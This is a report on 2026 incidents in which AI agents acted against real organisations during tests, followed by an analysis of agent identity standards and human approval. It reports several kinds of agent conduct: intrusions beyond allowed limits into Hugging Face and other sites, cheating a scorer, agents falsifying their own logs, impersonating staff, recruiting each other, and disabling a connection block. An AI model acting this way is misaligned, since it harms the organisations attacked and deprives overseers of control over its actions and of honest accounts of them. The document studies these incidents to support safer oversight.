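The National Academies expect controlled access to give defenders more time, but not to last. How much this helps depends on how fast defenders can use the time. Seven months may be plenty for a software company that can issue a fix in a week, but of little use to a factory that stops its machines for updates once a year.

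## What happens when an agent breaks in without being told to?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to attack it. This break-in is the best documented of several incidents that year in which agents acted against real organisations on their own initiative. Most of these incidents began during tests of hacking ability, for which the developer or tester had loosened the usual restraints.

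### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, a model must exploit a particular flaw in a program and capture a "flag", a piece of text that proves success. OpenAI ran the tasks in environments that were meant to have no internet access. To measure the most the models could do, it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. Each agent's instructions were to use only the intended flaw, with a warning that any other approach would fail.

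Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found afterwards that no model had solved 198 of them. These made up 22% of all the tasks, but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another too, but they all downloaded software packages from the same store inside OpenAI's network. On 8 July one of them began leaving messages there. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that by 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents got past their restrictions by exploiting flaws in software they were allowed to use and using credentials people had left exposed online.

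The attack grew out of a joint effort to cheat the scorer. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had wrongly concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They therefore looked on Hugging Face for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to help. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

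Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, the date given in Dubach's blog post on the incident. By then, the agents had run their own code on 41 of its production servers, taken credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. They went from a single server to that level of access in less than 13 hours. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, adds that they accessed four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read data.

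### How two companies found the same incident

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack run from start to finish by an autonomous agent system. By then, the company had found no tampering with public models or datasets and had told law enforcement. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

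The company did not know whose agents they were. It suggested in its notice that the attacker had used either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight model without restrictions. Those were sensible guesses, but both assumed that somebody was attacking on purpose. The logs on the company's servers could have looked the same whether or not anyone had ordered the attack.

During the investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines.

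On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research network led its staff to the ExploitGym agents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, so the companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced the link on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's notice. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the case would raise questions about liability.

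OpenAI could have found the problem much earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. Agents began leaving notes for one another during training in May, and late that month an internal team saw the notes and unauthorised internet access. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store, and responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. They repaired the known flaws, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July, one day before the new message board appeared.

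OpenAI acknowledges in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time what the communication between agents meant. The responders seem to have treated each discovery as a software fault. Fixing the software helped, but the same models resumed the same impossible tasks and found other flaws.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. It also invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They received about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited written reasoning, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used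 free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

This is much more than outsiders normally get to see, but OpenAI set the terms. It could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators could not run that model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. The questions agreed for the investigation did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned remedies would work.

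There was also too much evidence for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught a number of its errors, expect that they missed others, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Agents had also falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to find.

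The main facts still seem reliable because Hugging Face's logs, OpenAI's records and the message board support one another. The account of the agents' motives depends more on the transcripts and on GPT-5.6 Sol's interpretation of them.

METR has called for wider inquiries, which would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes address the cause. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

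### Why the agents did it

OpenAI attributes the behavior to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a good score. It says the agents were looking for the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that learning how the scorer worked seemed to be a more important motive. Their explanation fits the evidence better, because the agents could already produce the flags. It also points to a different remedy, since protecting the answers better would have done little to stop these agents.

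Transcripts that outsiders first read at the end of July show that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway because it would help the other agents. This contradicts Fortune (2026), which reported that month that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". A Hugging Face employee who helped write its report was more careful, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

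Training had rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time stamp and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that produced the main model and found that such probing had become more common as the run went on. Nobody told the agents to break into Hugging Face, but OpenAI had unintentionally taught the model that going beyond what a task allowed could earn a reward.

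The US agencies' definition of a control incident excludes actions directed by the operator or an adversary, which makes it harder to apply to the agents that joined late. These agents had read requests and assignments from other agents, and may have treated them as instructions because OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate. The agents that recruited them were not the operator, and it is hard to call them adversaries when they came from the same test.

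OpenAI has since measured how often its models compromise outside systems when they run with the software and standing instructions of its commercial products. In preliminary experiments, the rate was less than 1% of that in the research setting. This is encouraging, but the result comes from the company itself. A low rate per agent also gives less protection when agents can recruit each other. After a few agents started the attack, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during it joined in.

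### Exercises that reached real companies

Anthropic's models gained access to the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises between April and July 2026. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a partly machine-written entry in an incident database, attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments and says that Anthropic temporarily halted some training. Irregular, which ran the tests, writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had unintentionally left internet access available.

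Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May because of the same mistake at Irregular. Google says the model mistook their websites for part of the exercise and stopped in all three cases (TechRadar, *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing*, 2026). Irregular notified the AI companies in late July and says it contacted the affected organisations during its investigation.

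These agents were told to hack targets in an exercise, but the testers had failed to isolate it from real systems. Whether the agents acted without instructions depends on how the exercise described its targets and whether the model had reason to notice that it had left the exercise. Testers need better isolation to stop an agent from attacking the wrong computer by mistake, but an agent that continues after recognising the mistake also needs different training.

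Agents have also reached government systems, including the US State Department's visa forms. In June 2026 an agent accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received notice in September, at least nine weeks later.

### What the UK's tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident that July, while comparing two simulated networks. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, or about 8%, AISI found that an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions it counted, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. Because only two of the seven models took these actions, the overall 8% rate is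 a poor estimate of any one model's rate.

AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could fetch tools as a real attacker would, and it had switched off the models' hacking classifiers. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to vouch for the code, but a human reviewer rejected the code. Agents also sent malicious files to strangers and left login details that agents in other runs found and used.

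The damage seems to have been small. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet, colluded* (2026) reports that the agents' malware ran in at least 53 repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that no real-world harm is thought to have resulted. Both reports can be true if the repositories belonged to the agents or to people who lost nothing.

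It is unclear how far the agents understood what they were doing, though the effect on the reviewer who received the code was the same either way. Mythos 5 first wrote in its reasoning that the whole internet it could see might be a simulation. Later it treated GitHub as probably real, and during the attack it wrote that the consequences would be real too. AISI says the evidence so far is mixed and that it cannot tell when, or how firmly, the agent reached that view. A model that believes it is in a game may behave differently from one that knows it is deceiving a person.

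The way AISI set up the test partly explains what happened. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, the task was close to impossible, and AISI had no system for monitoring the runs live. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the tests began, and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI now wants evaluators to justify internet access for each test and to block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

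AISI has also tested for this behaviour in simulation, where GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs. The tests used different models, tasks and environments, so the gap between this figure and the 8% does not show that the behaviour has become more common. The result does suggest that the July incident was not a one-off.

### An impossible task at Epoch AI's expense

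In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, tested whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to ten problems that did not exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The instructions repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon with the model's built-in safeguards on, though Epoch AI has not verified which model it was.

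On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's website for administrator passwords and private records. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* gives the number as 80. Epoch AI noticed and opened a "hotline" through which the agents could write to its staff. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that in three hours Epoch AI received 487 messages, some from agents posing as its employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had set up, or more than three a second. Trajectory Labs found out about the probing by reading the transcripts and told Epoch AI the next morning.

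The two organisations moved the experiment to a copy of the website. On 23 October some agents recognised it as a copy and found their way back to the real one. Epoch AI agreed to further tests from 26 October that might reach its live site, and received another 65,000 requests. In a last set of tests without internet access, the agents tried to disable a fake control that appeared to block their connection, and succeeded in all three runs that finished. Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026).

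Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) confirms that agents probed the site and impersonated staff but accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs had not told the agents to hack anything or impersonate anyone. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs admits it should have asked Epoch AI's permission first.

The instruction "never give up" rules out the most obvious harmless response to an impossible task, reporting that it is impossible, though it does not order the agent to break in. The experiment therefore shows what this model may do under that pressure, but not how often an agent with a sensible instruction would do the same.

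### How the cases compare

| Incident | Instruction | Safeguards | Harm | When the affected party knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Exploit one named flaw and use no other method | Hacking classifiers off; internet blocked, but not securely | Stolen credentials and code, control of servers | The intrusion within about 2 days, its source after 9 |
| Anthropic's tests | Complete a hacking exercise | Internet left on by mistake | Access to three organisations' systems | For the earliest, perhaps three months or more |
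| Google's tests | Complete a hacking exercise | Internet left on by mistake | Access to three companies' systems | Perhaps seven weeks or more |
| AISI's tests | Solve a hacking challenge, with no ban on deceiving people | Hacking classifiers off, internet on deliberately | Attempts to deceive strangers, limited effects | Unclear; AISI noticed after about 3 days |
| Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI | Find answers that did not exist and never give up | Model's own safeguards on, internet on | Probing and impersonation, no private data accessed | The probing the same day, its source the next morning |

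The delays for Anthropic and Google are based on the assumption that no victim discovered the intrusion by itself before the AI company did.

Switching off a model's safeguards cannot be the whole cause, since the agents that attacked Epoch AI had theirs on. Impossible or nearly impossible tasks are a more consistent feature, appearing in the OpenAI, AISI and Trajectory Labs cases, which also produced the most determined behaviour. An ordinary company could assign such a task by accident, for example by asking an agent to fetch a file that someone has deleted. OpenAI's agents left their first note in May while looking for a file they could not reach.

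All five cases come from tests, however, so they can't show how common such incidents are in ordinary use. Most companies do not launch tens of thousands of agents at once and leave some running for days. They also have fewer people reading transcripts, so they might miss an incident that a laboratory would catch.

The victims that discovered the agents most quickly were monitoring their own systems. Hugging Face and Epoch AI both noticed the agents before anyone warned them. Both are technical organisations that work on AI, whereas a small business would be more likely to depend on a warning from the tester. Irregular's warnings came in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure had made the subject news. Since then, governments have begun to write rules on reporting.

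Outsiders have also found cases that no company had announced. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents about 18,000 posts on an almost abandoned German-language wiki, where agents shared answers to a timed research task. The agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. The researchers believe these agents were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face. They also think OpenAI's staff had discovered the activity, because it dropped sharply a day later. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that within hours of the first news report in September, volunteers began to find other sites that agents had used, so there are probably more cases than those now known.

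### Whose agent it was, and why it acted

The agents on the wiki identified themselves as OpenAI's, which is useful evidence but not proof. The evidence linking OpenAI's agents to a May 2026 attack on RubyGems, a public index of software packages for the Ruby programming language, is weaker, and the link remains unconfirmed. OpenAI's report shows that some of its agents had internet access by late May, so a connection is possible. The report also describes a malicious Ruby package, but the agents used that one in July, against the software store in OpenAI's own network.

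Even when the developer knows the agent was its own and has the full record, it may not know why the agent acted. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that an agent had written scripts to copy email but had never run them. The company suspects the cause was the agent's training against prompt injection, which is supposed to prevent this kind of theft. To teach a model to resist injected instructions, a developer has to show it many examples of them, and instructions to send out private email are among the most common. A model might learn the pattern of the attack while learning to refuse it.

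The same scripts could have other explanations. The agent may have read planted text and begun to obey it before stopping, or it may have tried a shortcut to its real task and abandoned it. If OpenAI is right, the training data needs to change, and more training of the same kind could make the problem worse. The agent's written reasoning may support one of these explanations, but a model's account of its reasons is not always accurate. A better test would be to train a similar model without the suspect examples and see whether it still writes such scripts. Training a large model is expensive, and if the behaviour is rare, it could take many runs to see any difference.

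## How can an agent's action be traced to the person who authorised it?

The laboratories behind the incidents of 2026 had transcripts of what their agents did. A company that deploys an agent may have only the logs of the systems the agent used, which record the account used for each action. If the agent works through an employee's login, the logs show the employee's name whether the employee or the agent acted.

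### Why a borrowed login hides the agent

After someone logs in to a payment system, their computer sends a token with each request, and the system attributes every request with that token to them. An agent that holds the token or the password sends requests that look the same. Suppose a log shows that the account of an employee, Ortiz, approved a payment. Ortiz may have approved it himself, told an agent to approve it, or given the agent another task during which it approved the payment unasked. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that a log kept under the employee's account can't show which of these happened. The company may then blame Ortiz for a mistake the agent made, or Ortiz could commit fraud and blame the agent.

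People now commonly give agents their personal and work credentials, according to NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*. Many also run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts, which is convenient but lets the agent do almost anything the user can. Some agents can ask the user for more information during a task, and the user may respond by typing in a password. The Model Context Protocol warns against using this feature to request sensitive information, but the warning doesn't stop an agent from doing so.

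NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and rights, and linking them to the person or system that operates it. A log could then show that Ortiz's purchasing agent approved the payment on Ortiz's behalf.

### Following one invoice

A delegation chain is the sequence of grants of authority, from a person to an agent and from that agent to others, under which an agent acts. Suppose Ortiz asks a purchasing agent to pay invoice 318, for $4,200. The purchasing agent calls a payment agent, which calls the bank's interface. Ortiz's company runs an authorisation server, a program that issues signed tokens.

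1. Ortiz logs in and approves the task. The server issues a token to the purchasing agent.
2. The purchasing agent sends the server this token and proof of its own identity, and asks for a token that the payment agent can use. The server checks that the new token would allow nothing extra and would expire no later than the old one.
3. The payment agent exchanges its token in the same way for one that only the bank will accept.
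4. The bank checks the server's signature, the expiry time, the amount and the account before it pays. It logs the token's identifier, so the company can later match the payment to Ortiz's request.

The tokens might record the following:

| Where the token is valid | On whose behalf | By which agent | For what | Until when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchasing system | Ortiz | Purchasing agent | Read invoice 318 and request its payment | 15:00 |
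| Payment agent | Ortiz | Purchasing agent | Request one payment of $4,200 to the supplier's account on file | 14:10 |
| Bank | Ortiz, for the company | Payment agent, called by the purchasing agent | Make one payment of $4,200 to that account | 14:05 |

The rights at each step should be those that the previous step, the company's limits on the agent and the task all allow:

Rᵢ = Rᵢ₋₁ ∩ Aᵢ ∩ Tᵢ

Here R₀ is everything Ortiz may do, Aᵢ is the most the company ever lets agent i do, and Tᵢ is what this step requires. For a spending limit, the intersection is the smallest number. If Ortiz may approve $10,000, the purchasing agent $5,000 and the payment agent $50,000 (because it serves the whole company), the limit for this invoice is still $4,200.

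A payment agent that used its own standing rights would accept any request up to $50,000, including one that Ortiz could not have approved himself, which is the confused deputy problem again. With the narrowed token, planted text might cause the payment agent to try to send $40,000 to a stranger, but the bank would refuse the payment.

The invoice example also shows that short-lived credentials, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend, are not enough without limits on what the agent may do. An agent can still use a token that expires in three minutes to move $50,000 if nobody has limited the amount.

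### What the proposed standards do

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper from February, propose building such systems mainly from standards that already exist. Each would do a different part of the work:

- OpenID Connect handles authentication. It gives the company's systems a signed statement that Ortiz has logged in.
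- OAuth handles authorisation. It lets Ortiz grant an agent limited access through a token, without handing over his password.
- SPIFFE gives running software a cryptographic identity. A companion program, SPIRE, checks the software before issuing one, so the server can tell the real purchasing agent from an impostor.

Basic OAuth is too coarse to limit an agent to paying a particular invoice, because a traditional token might authorise payments without specifying details such as the amount and payee. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can add those details, and another specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry the limits through a chain of agents. A further extension, DPoP, ties a token to a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

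OAuth's token exchange specification also has a field named "act", which identifies the current agent, with any earlier agents nested inside it. The recipient is supposed to base its decision on the current agent and treat the earlier ones as information only. The bank's records could therefore lead an investigator back to the purchasing agent, but the bank would not normally refuse a payment because that agent was involved.

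Booth and colleagues leave several hard questions open, including how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to tie each action to a person's approval in a way that nobody can later deny. They limit the initial project to agents inside organisations and exclude outside agents from untrusted sources. In its response to NIST, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a mismatch between the detailed answers that agents and their users expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place. The mismatch is probably worst at the last step of the invoice chain, where the bank has to trust a server that another company runs.

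### What NIST has issued since

On 17 February 2026 NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols and security research, according to Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*. A NIST concept paper drew about 650 responses. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said more respondents favoured adapting existing standards than replacing them, Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports. In September NIST described a plan to demonstrate agent identity in software development and issued guidance on managing tokens, according to FedScoop.

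The most substantial result so far is the set of ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). They would give each agent its own accountable identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. They also call for access to be minimal, temporary and revocable, and for the rules on what an agent may do to be separate from the model that generates the actions it attempts. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

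NIST has also published a summary of the comments, but the promised practice guide, with example systems built in its laboratory, had not yet appeared. In mid-November the project was still taking comments on a rolling basis, according to *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* from the NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project. None of this binds companies, though the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence regulators' expectations and procurement standards.

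### Registers and logs

A token that names "purchasing agent 12" helps only if someone can look up what that agent is. A company therefore needs a register that lists each agent's owner, purpose, access and planned retirement. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) recommends that temporary agents expire automatically and that the owners of long-lived ones regularly justify their access. SCIM, another standard in the concept paper, could create, update and revoke an agent's accounts across many systems at once. Agents that employees install on their own laptops are the hardest to register, because the security team may not know about them.

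An internal register does not help a website or a bank identify a stranger's agent, which is one reason for the proposed federal register of trusted agents.

Investigators also need logs that nobody has altered. One common method stores a hash, a short fingerprint, with each entry and calculates it from the new entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

If an intruder changes entry 40 in a log of 100, the hash for that entry no longer matches. If the intruder recalculates that hash, the later ones no longer match either. An intruder who controls the entire log could recalculate them all, so the company has to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the intruder can't reach. Such a log is tamper-evident, which means it reveals changes but does not prevent them. It also can't reveal that an entry was false when the agent wrote it.

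For this reason, the Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar advises companies to rely on logs from the systems an agent acts on, and to treat the agent's own account as a claim rather than evidence. The advice seems sound, because some of the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face case falsified their own records. In the invoice example, the bank's log would be stronger evidence of the payment than the payment agent's summary.

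He also objects that the October practices on control incidents tell organisations to monitor the model, harness, host and network, but not the identities and tokens a deployed agent uses to act. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says the practices do refer to a NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens. However, protecting a token is different from monitoring how an agent uses it.

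Companies need to keep these logs for months. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent accessed the Medicare portal, and Google took roughly four months to confirm one of Gemini's intrusions in May, TechRadar reports. A victim that deleted its logs after 60 days and learned of the intrusion only from the AI company would have nothing left to check.

### How many agents identify themselves

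A program that visits a website usually identifies itself with a line of text called the User-Agent string, which any other program can copy. A request is much harder to fake if the agent's operator signs it with a private key and the website checks the signature against a public key the operator has published.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, that signed its requests. Seven had published stable User-Agent strings and network addresses that websites could check. Six used User-Agent strings resembling Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, so their traffic looked like a person's. For 21 of the 30, the index found no documentation that the agent disclosed by default that it was an AI system.

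Websites may block agents that identify themselves, which gives developers a reason not to identify their agents. BrowserUse markets an agent that gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works like a human assistant, and so need not obey the file in which a website lists what automated visitors may not read. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Signing is therefore unlikely to spread far unless websites give signed agents better access than unsigned ones.

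Developers also published little about safety. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Their main findings list four agents with a safety report on the agent itself rather than the underlying model, but a case study in the paper counts two.

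These figures describe the agents' documentation, because the researchers did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the developers four weeks to make corrections but received substantive comments on only four agents. Some agents may identify themselves even though their developers have not said so publicly, and others may have changed since 2025.

### What a valid signature can't show

A valid signature shows which agent acted and on whose authority, but not whether someone had hijacked the agent or whether it had understood its orders. If an attacker replaced the supplier's bank details before Ortiz approved the invoice, every token in the chain would name the attacker's account, and every signature would be valid. Investigators could still follow the chain back to the supplier record.

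Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. A statement of intent could help a bank notice when an action doesn't match it, such as when a payment is labelled as a refund. But the model that chose the action would also write the statement, so a hijacked agent could state a false purpose without detecting that it was false.

If the Philadelphia police had received the false tip as a signed request, they could have traced it to Anthropic within minutes, but they would not have known whether anyone had asked the model to send it. To find that out, an investigator needs the user's request and everything the model read before it sent the tip. The concept paper proposes tracking where prompts and other inputs came from, which would do more than a better signature to show whether the model was hijacked or acted without instructions.

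Signatures also reveal little about agents that break in. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no reason to sign their requests, and used other people's credentials. Most human visitors don't sign their requests either, so a website that treated all unsigned traffic as suspicious would flag them too.

### The privacy objection

Identifying every agent could also identify the people who use agents. Someone can now read about an illness or look for a divorce lawyer without giving a name. If an agent did this for them and attached the same identifier to every request, websites could combine their records into a detailed profile of that person. The records that help most in an investigation, the user's prompts and the documents the agent read, are also among the most sensitive.

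Arguably, a website often needs to know only which company runs an agent. ChatGPT Agent's signature, for example, lets a site confirm that a request came from OpenAI's product, while OpenAI can keep the link to a particular user in its own records. The site can complain to OpenAI, or a court can order OpenAI to name the user. This conceals users' identities from websites but not from OpenAI, and it gives a few large companies a record of what millions of people do.

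A system can also give the same user a different pseudonym at each site, which OpenID Connect already allows. Two sites then could not match their records by pseudonym, though a delivery address or card number might still identify the user. The company that issues the pseudonyms can also link them to each other.

The strongest reply is to ask for identification only when an action could harm someone else. Biometric Update explains that NIST intends organisations to apply its tenets according to the risk of an agent's transactions, its environment, and the data and tools it can use. An agent that moves a company's money should identify who authorised it, but one that reads a public web page may not need to. In the invoice example, Ortiz would lose little privacy because her employer already records who approves payments. Private users would lose more. The February paper left them for possible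 later work, but NIST has since decided to cover them.

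## What can human approval, monitoring and shutdown achieve?

Signatures and logs help a company reconstruct what an agent did. To prevent or limit damage, someone also has to be able to stop the agent or undo its work. Companies combine several kinds of oversight, which the purchasing agent that pays Ortiz's invoices can illustrate:

- Approval before an action: the agent prepares a payment and waits until Ortiz approves it.
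- Live monitoring: the agent pays without asking, while a person or a program watches and can interrupt it.
- Review afterwards: someone checks a sample of the day's payments and reverses the wrong ones.
- Autonomy that grows with the record: the agent starts with small payments to known suppliers, and the company raises its limit if it makes few mistakes.

Approval protects best against a single bad action, because nothing happens until a person agrees. It also takes the most human time.

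### How many reviewers a company needs

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 60 actions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to review one action. The number of reviewers on duty at any time would have to be

1,000 × 60 × 30 / 3,600 = 500

That is one person working without breaks for every two agents, which would cancel much of the saving from using agents. If only 1% of actions go to a person, five reviewers are enough.

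Everything then depends on which 1% they see. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, so the agents attempt six harmful actions an hour. If the company picks the 1% at random, 99% of the harmful actions go through unseen. If software picks out risky actions instead, the share of harmful actions that the company stops is

s × r

where s is the share of harmful actions that the software sends to a person, and r is the share of those that the person rejects. With s = 90% and r = 80%, the company stops 72% of them.

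Even with selection this good, reviewers would see about 110 acceptable requests for every one they should reject. Each reviewer would have to spot one bad request in nearly an hour of approving good ones. Sending more actions to reviewers would raise s but probably lower r, because people pay less attention when almost every request is fine.

### Singapore's framework

On this choice, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that humans approve high-stakes actions, irreversible ones such as payments and deletions, and unusual ones such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own limits, for instance on purchases above a certain amount. IMDA first issued the framework in January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework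 for Agentic AI* (2026), and published version 1.5 on 20 May after more than 60 companies had commented.

IMDA prefers that software outside the model enforce these checkpoints, because a model may fail to follow an instruction to ask first. It also advises organisations to deny an action by default when nobody is available to approve it or no approval policy covers it.

One of its case studies comes from Dayos, a company that replaced its system for internal IT requests with an agent. Dayos scored each type of support ticket by how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

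| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Resolve the ticket once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample later |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, accounting updates | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

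The percentages describe one company's workload and are not a target. At 1,000 agents, sending 30% of individual actions to people would take 150 reviewers. Dayos needs far fewer because its engineers approve a proposed fix, not each of the many log and system checks the agent may have made to arrive at it. Reviewing one plan instead of 20 steps saves time, provided the agent then does only what the plan describes.

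Dayos treats everything in the 60% group as fully reversible, which seems optimistic. An engineer can reset a password again, but if an impostor requested the first reset, he may have copied files in the meantime. He would also be the user who confirms the agent's proposal. The groups also seem to overlap, since many access requests are requests to change permissions. The agent reads each ticket and judges how urgent and complex it is, so an attacker might word a risky request to look routine. Fixed limits on the agent's access would protect Dayos better against this than the agent's judgement would.

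### How people approve and interrupt agents

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users can avoid the prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, which takes effort to configure, or by turning all prompts off, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. Anthropic built auto mode as a safer way to skip the prompts.

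In data Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. The figure was over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to watch for trouble instead of checking each step.

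This may be a sensible use of users' attention, but the data can't show whether it is safe, because they don't include how often users approved something harmful or whether their interruptions came in time. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic cautions, in text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that part of the shift may come from users adjusting a default they found too restrictive.

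People can interrupt an agent only while they are watching it. Half of Claude Code's turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages) lasted less than about 45 seconds, which is short enough to follow. But in January 2026 one turn in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen that long. The equivalent figure in October 2025 was under 25 minutes, according to jc-aiwiki.

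IMDA advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide, to check whether they are still paying attention. A low override rate may mean that reviewers are approving everything without thinking, or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. If one action in 100 deserves rejection, a careful reviewer and one who rejects one request in 100 at random will have about the same override rate. An organisation can tell them apart by mixing in harmless test requests that ought to be rejected and counting how many the reviewer approves.

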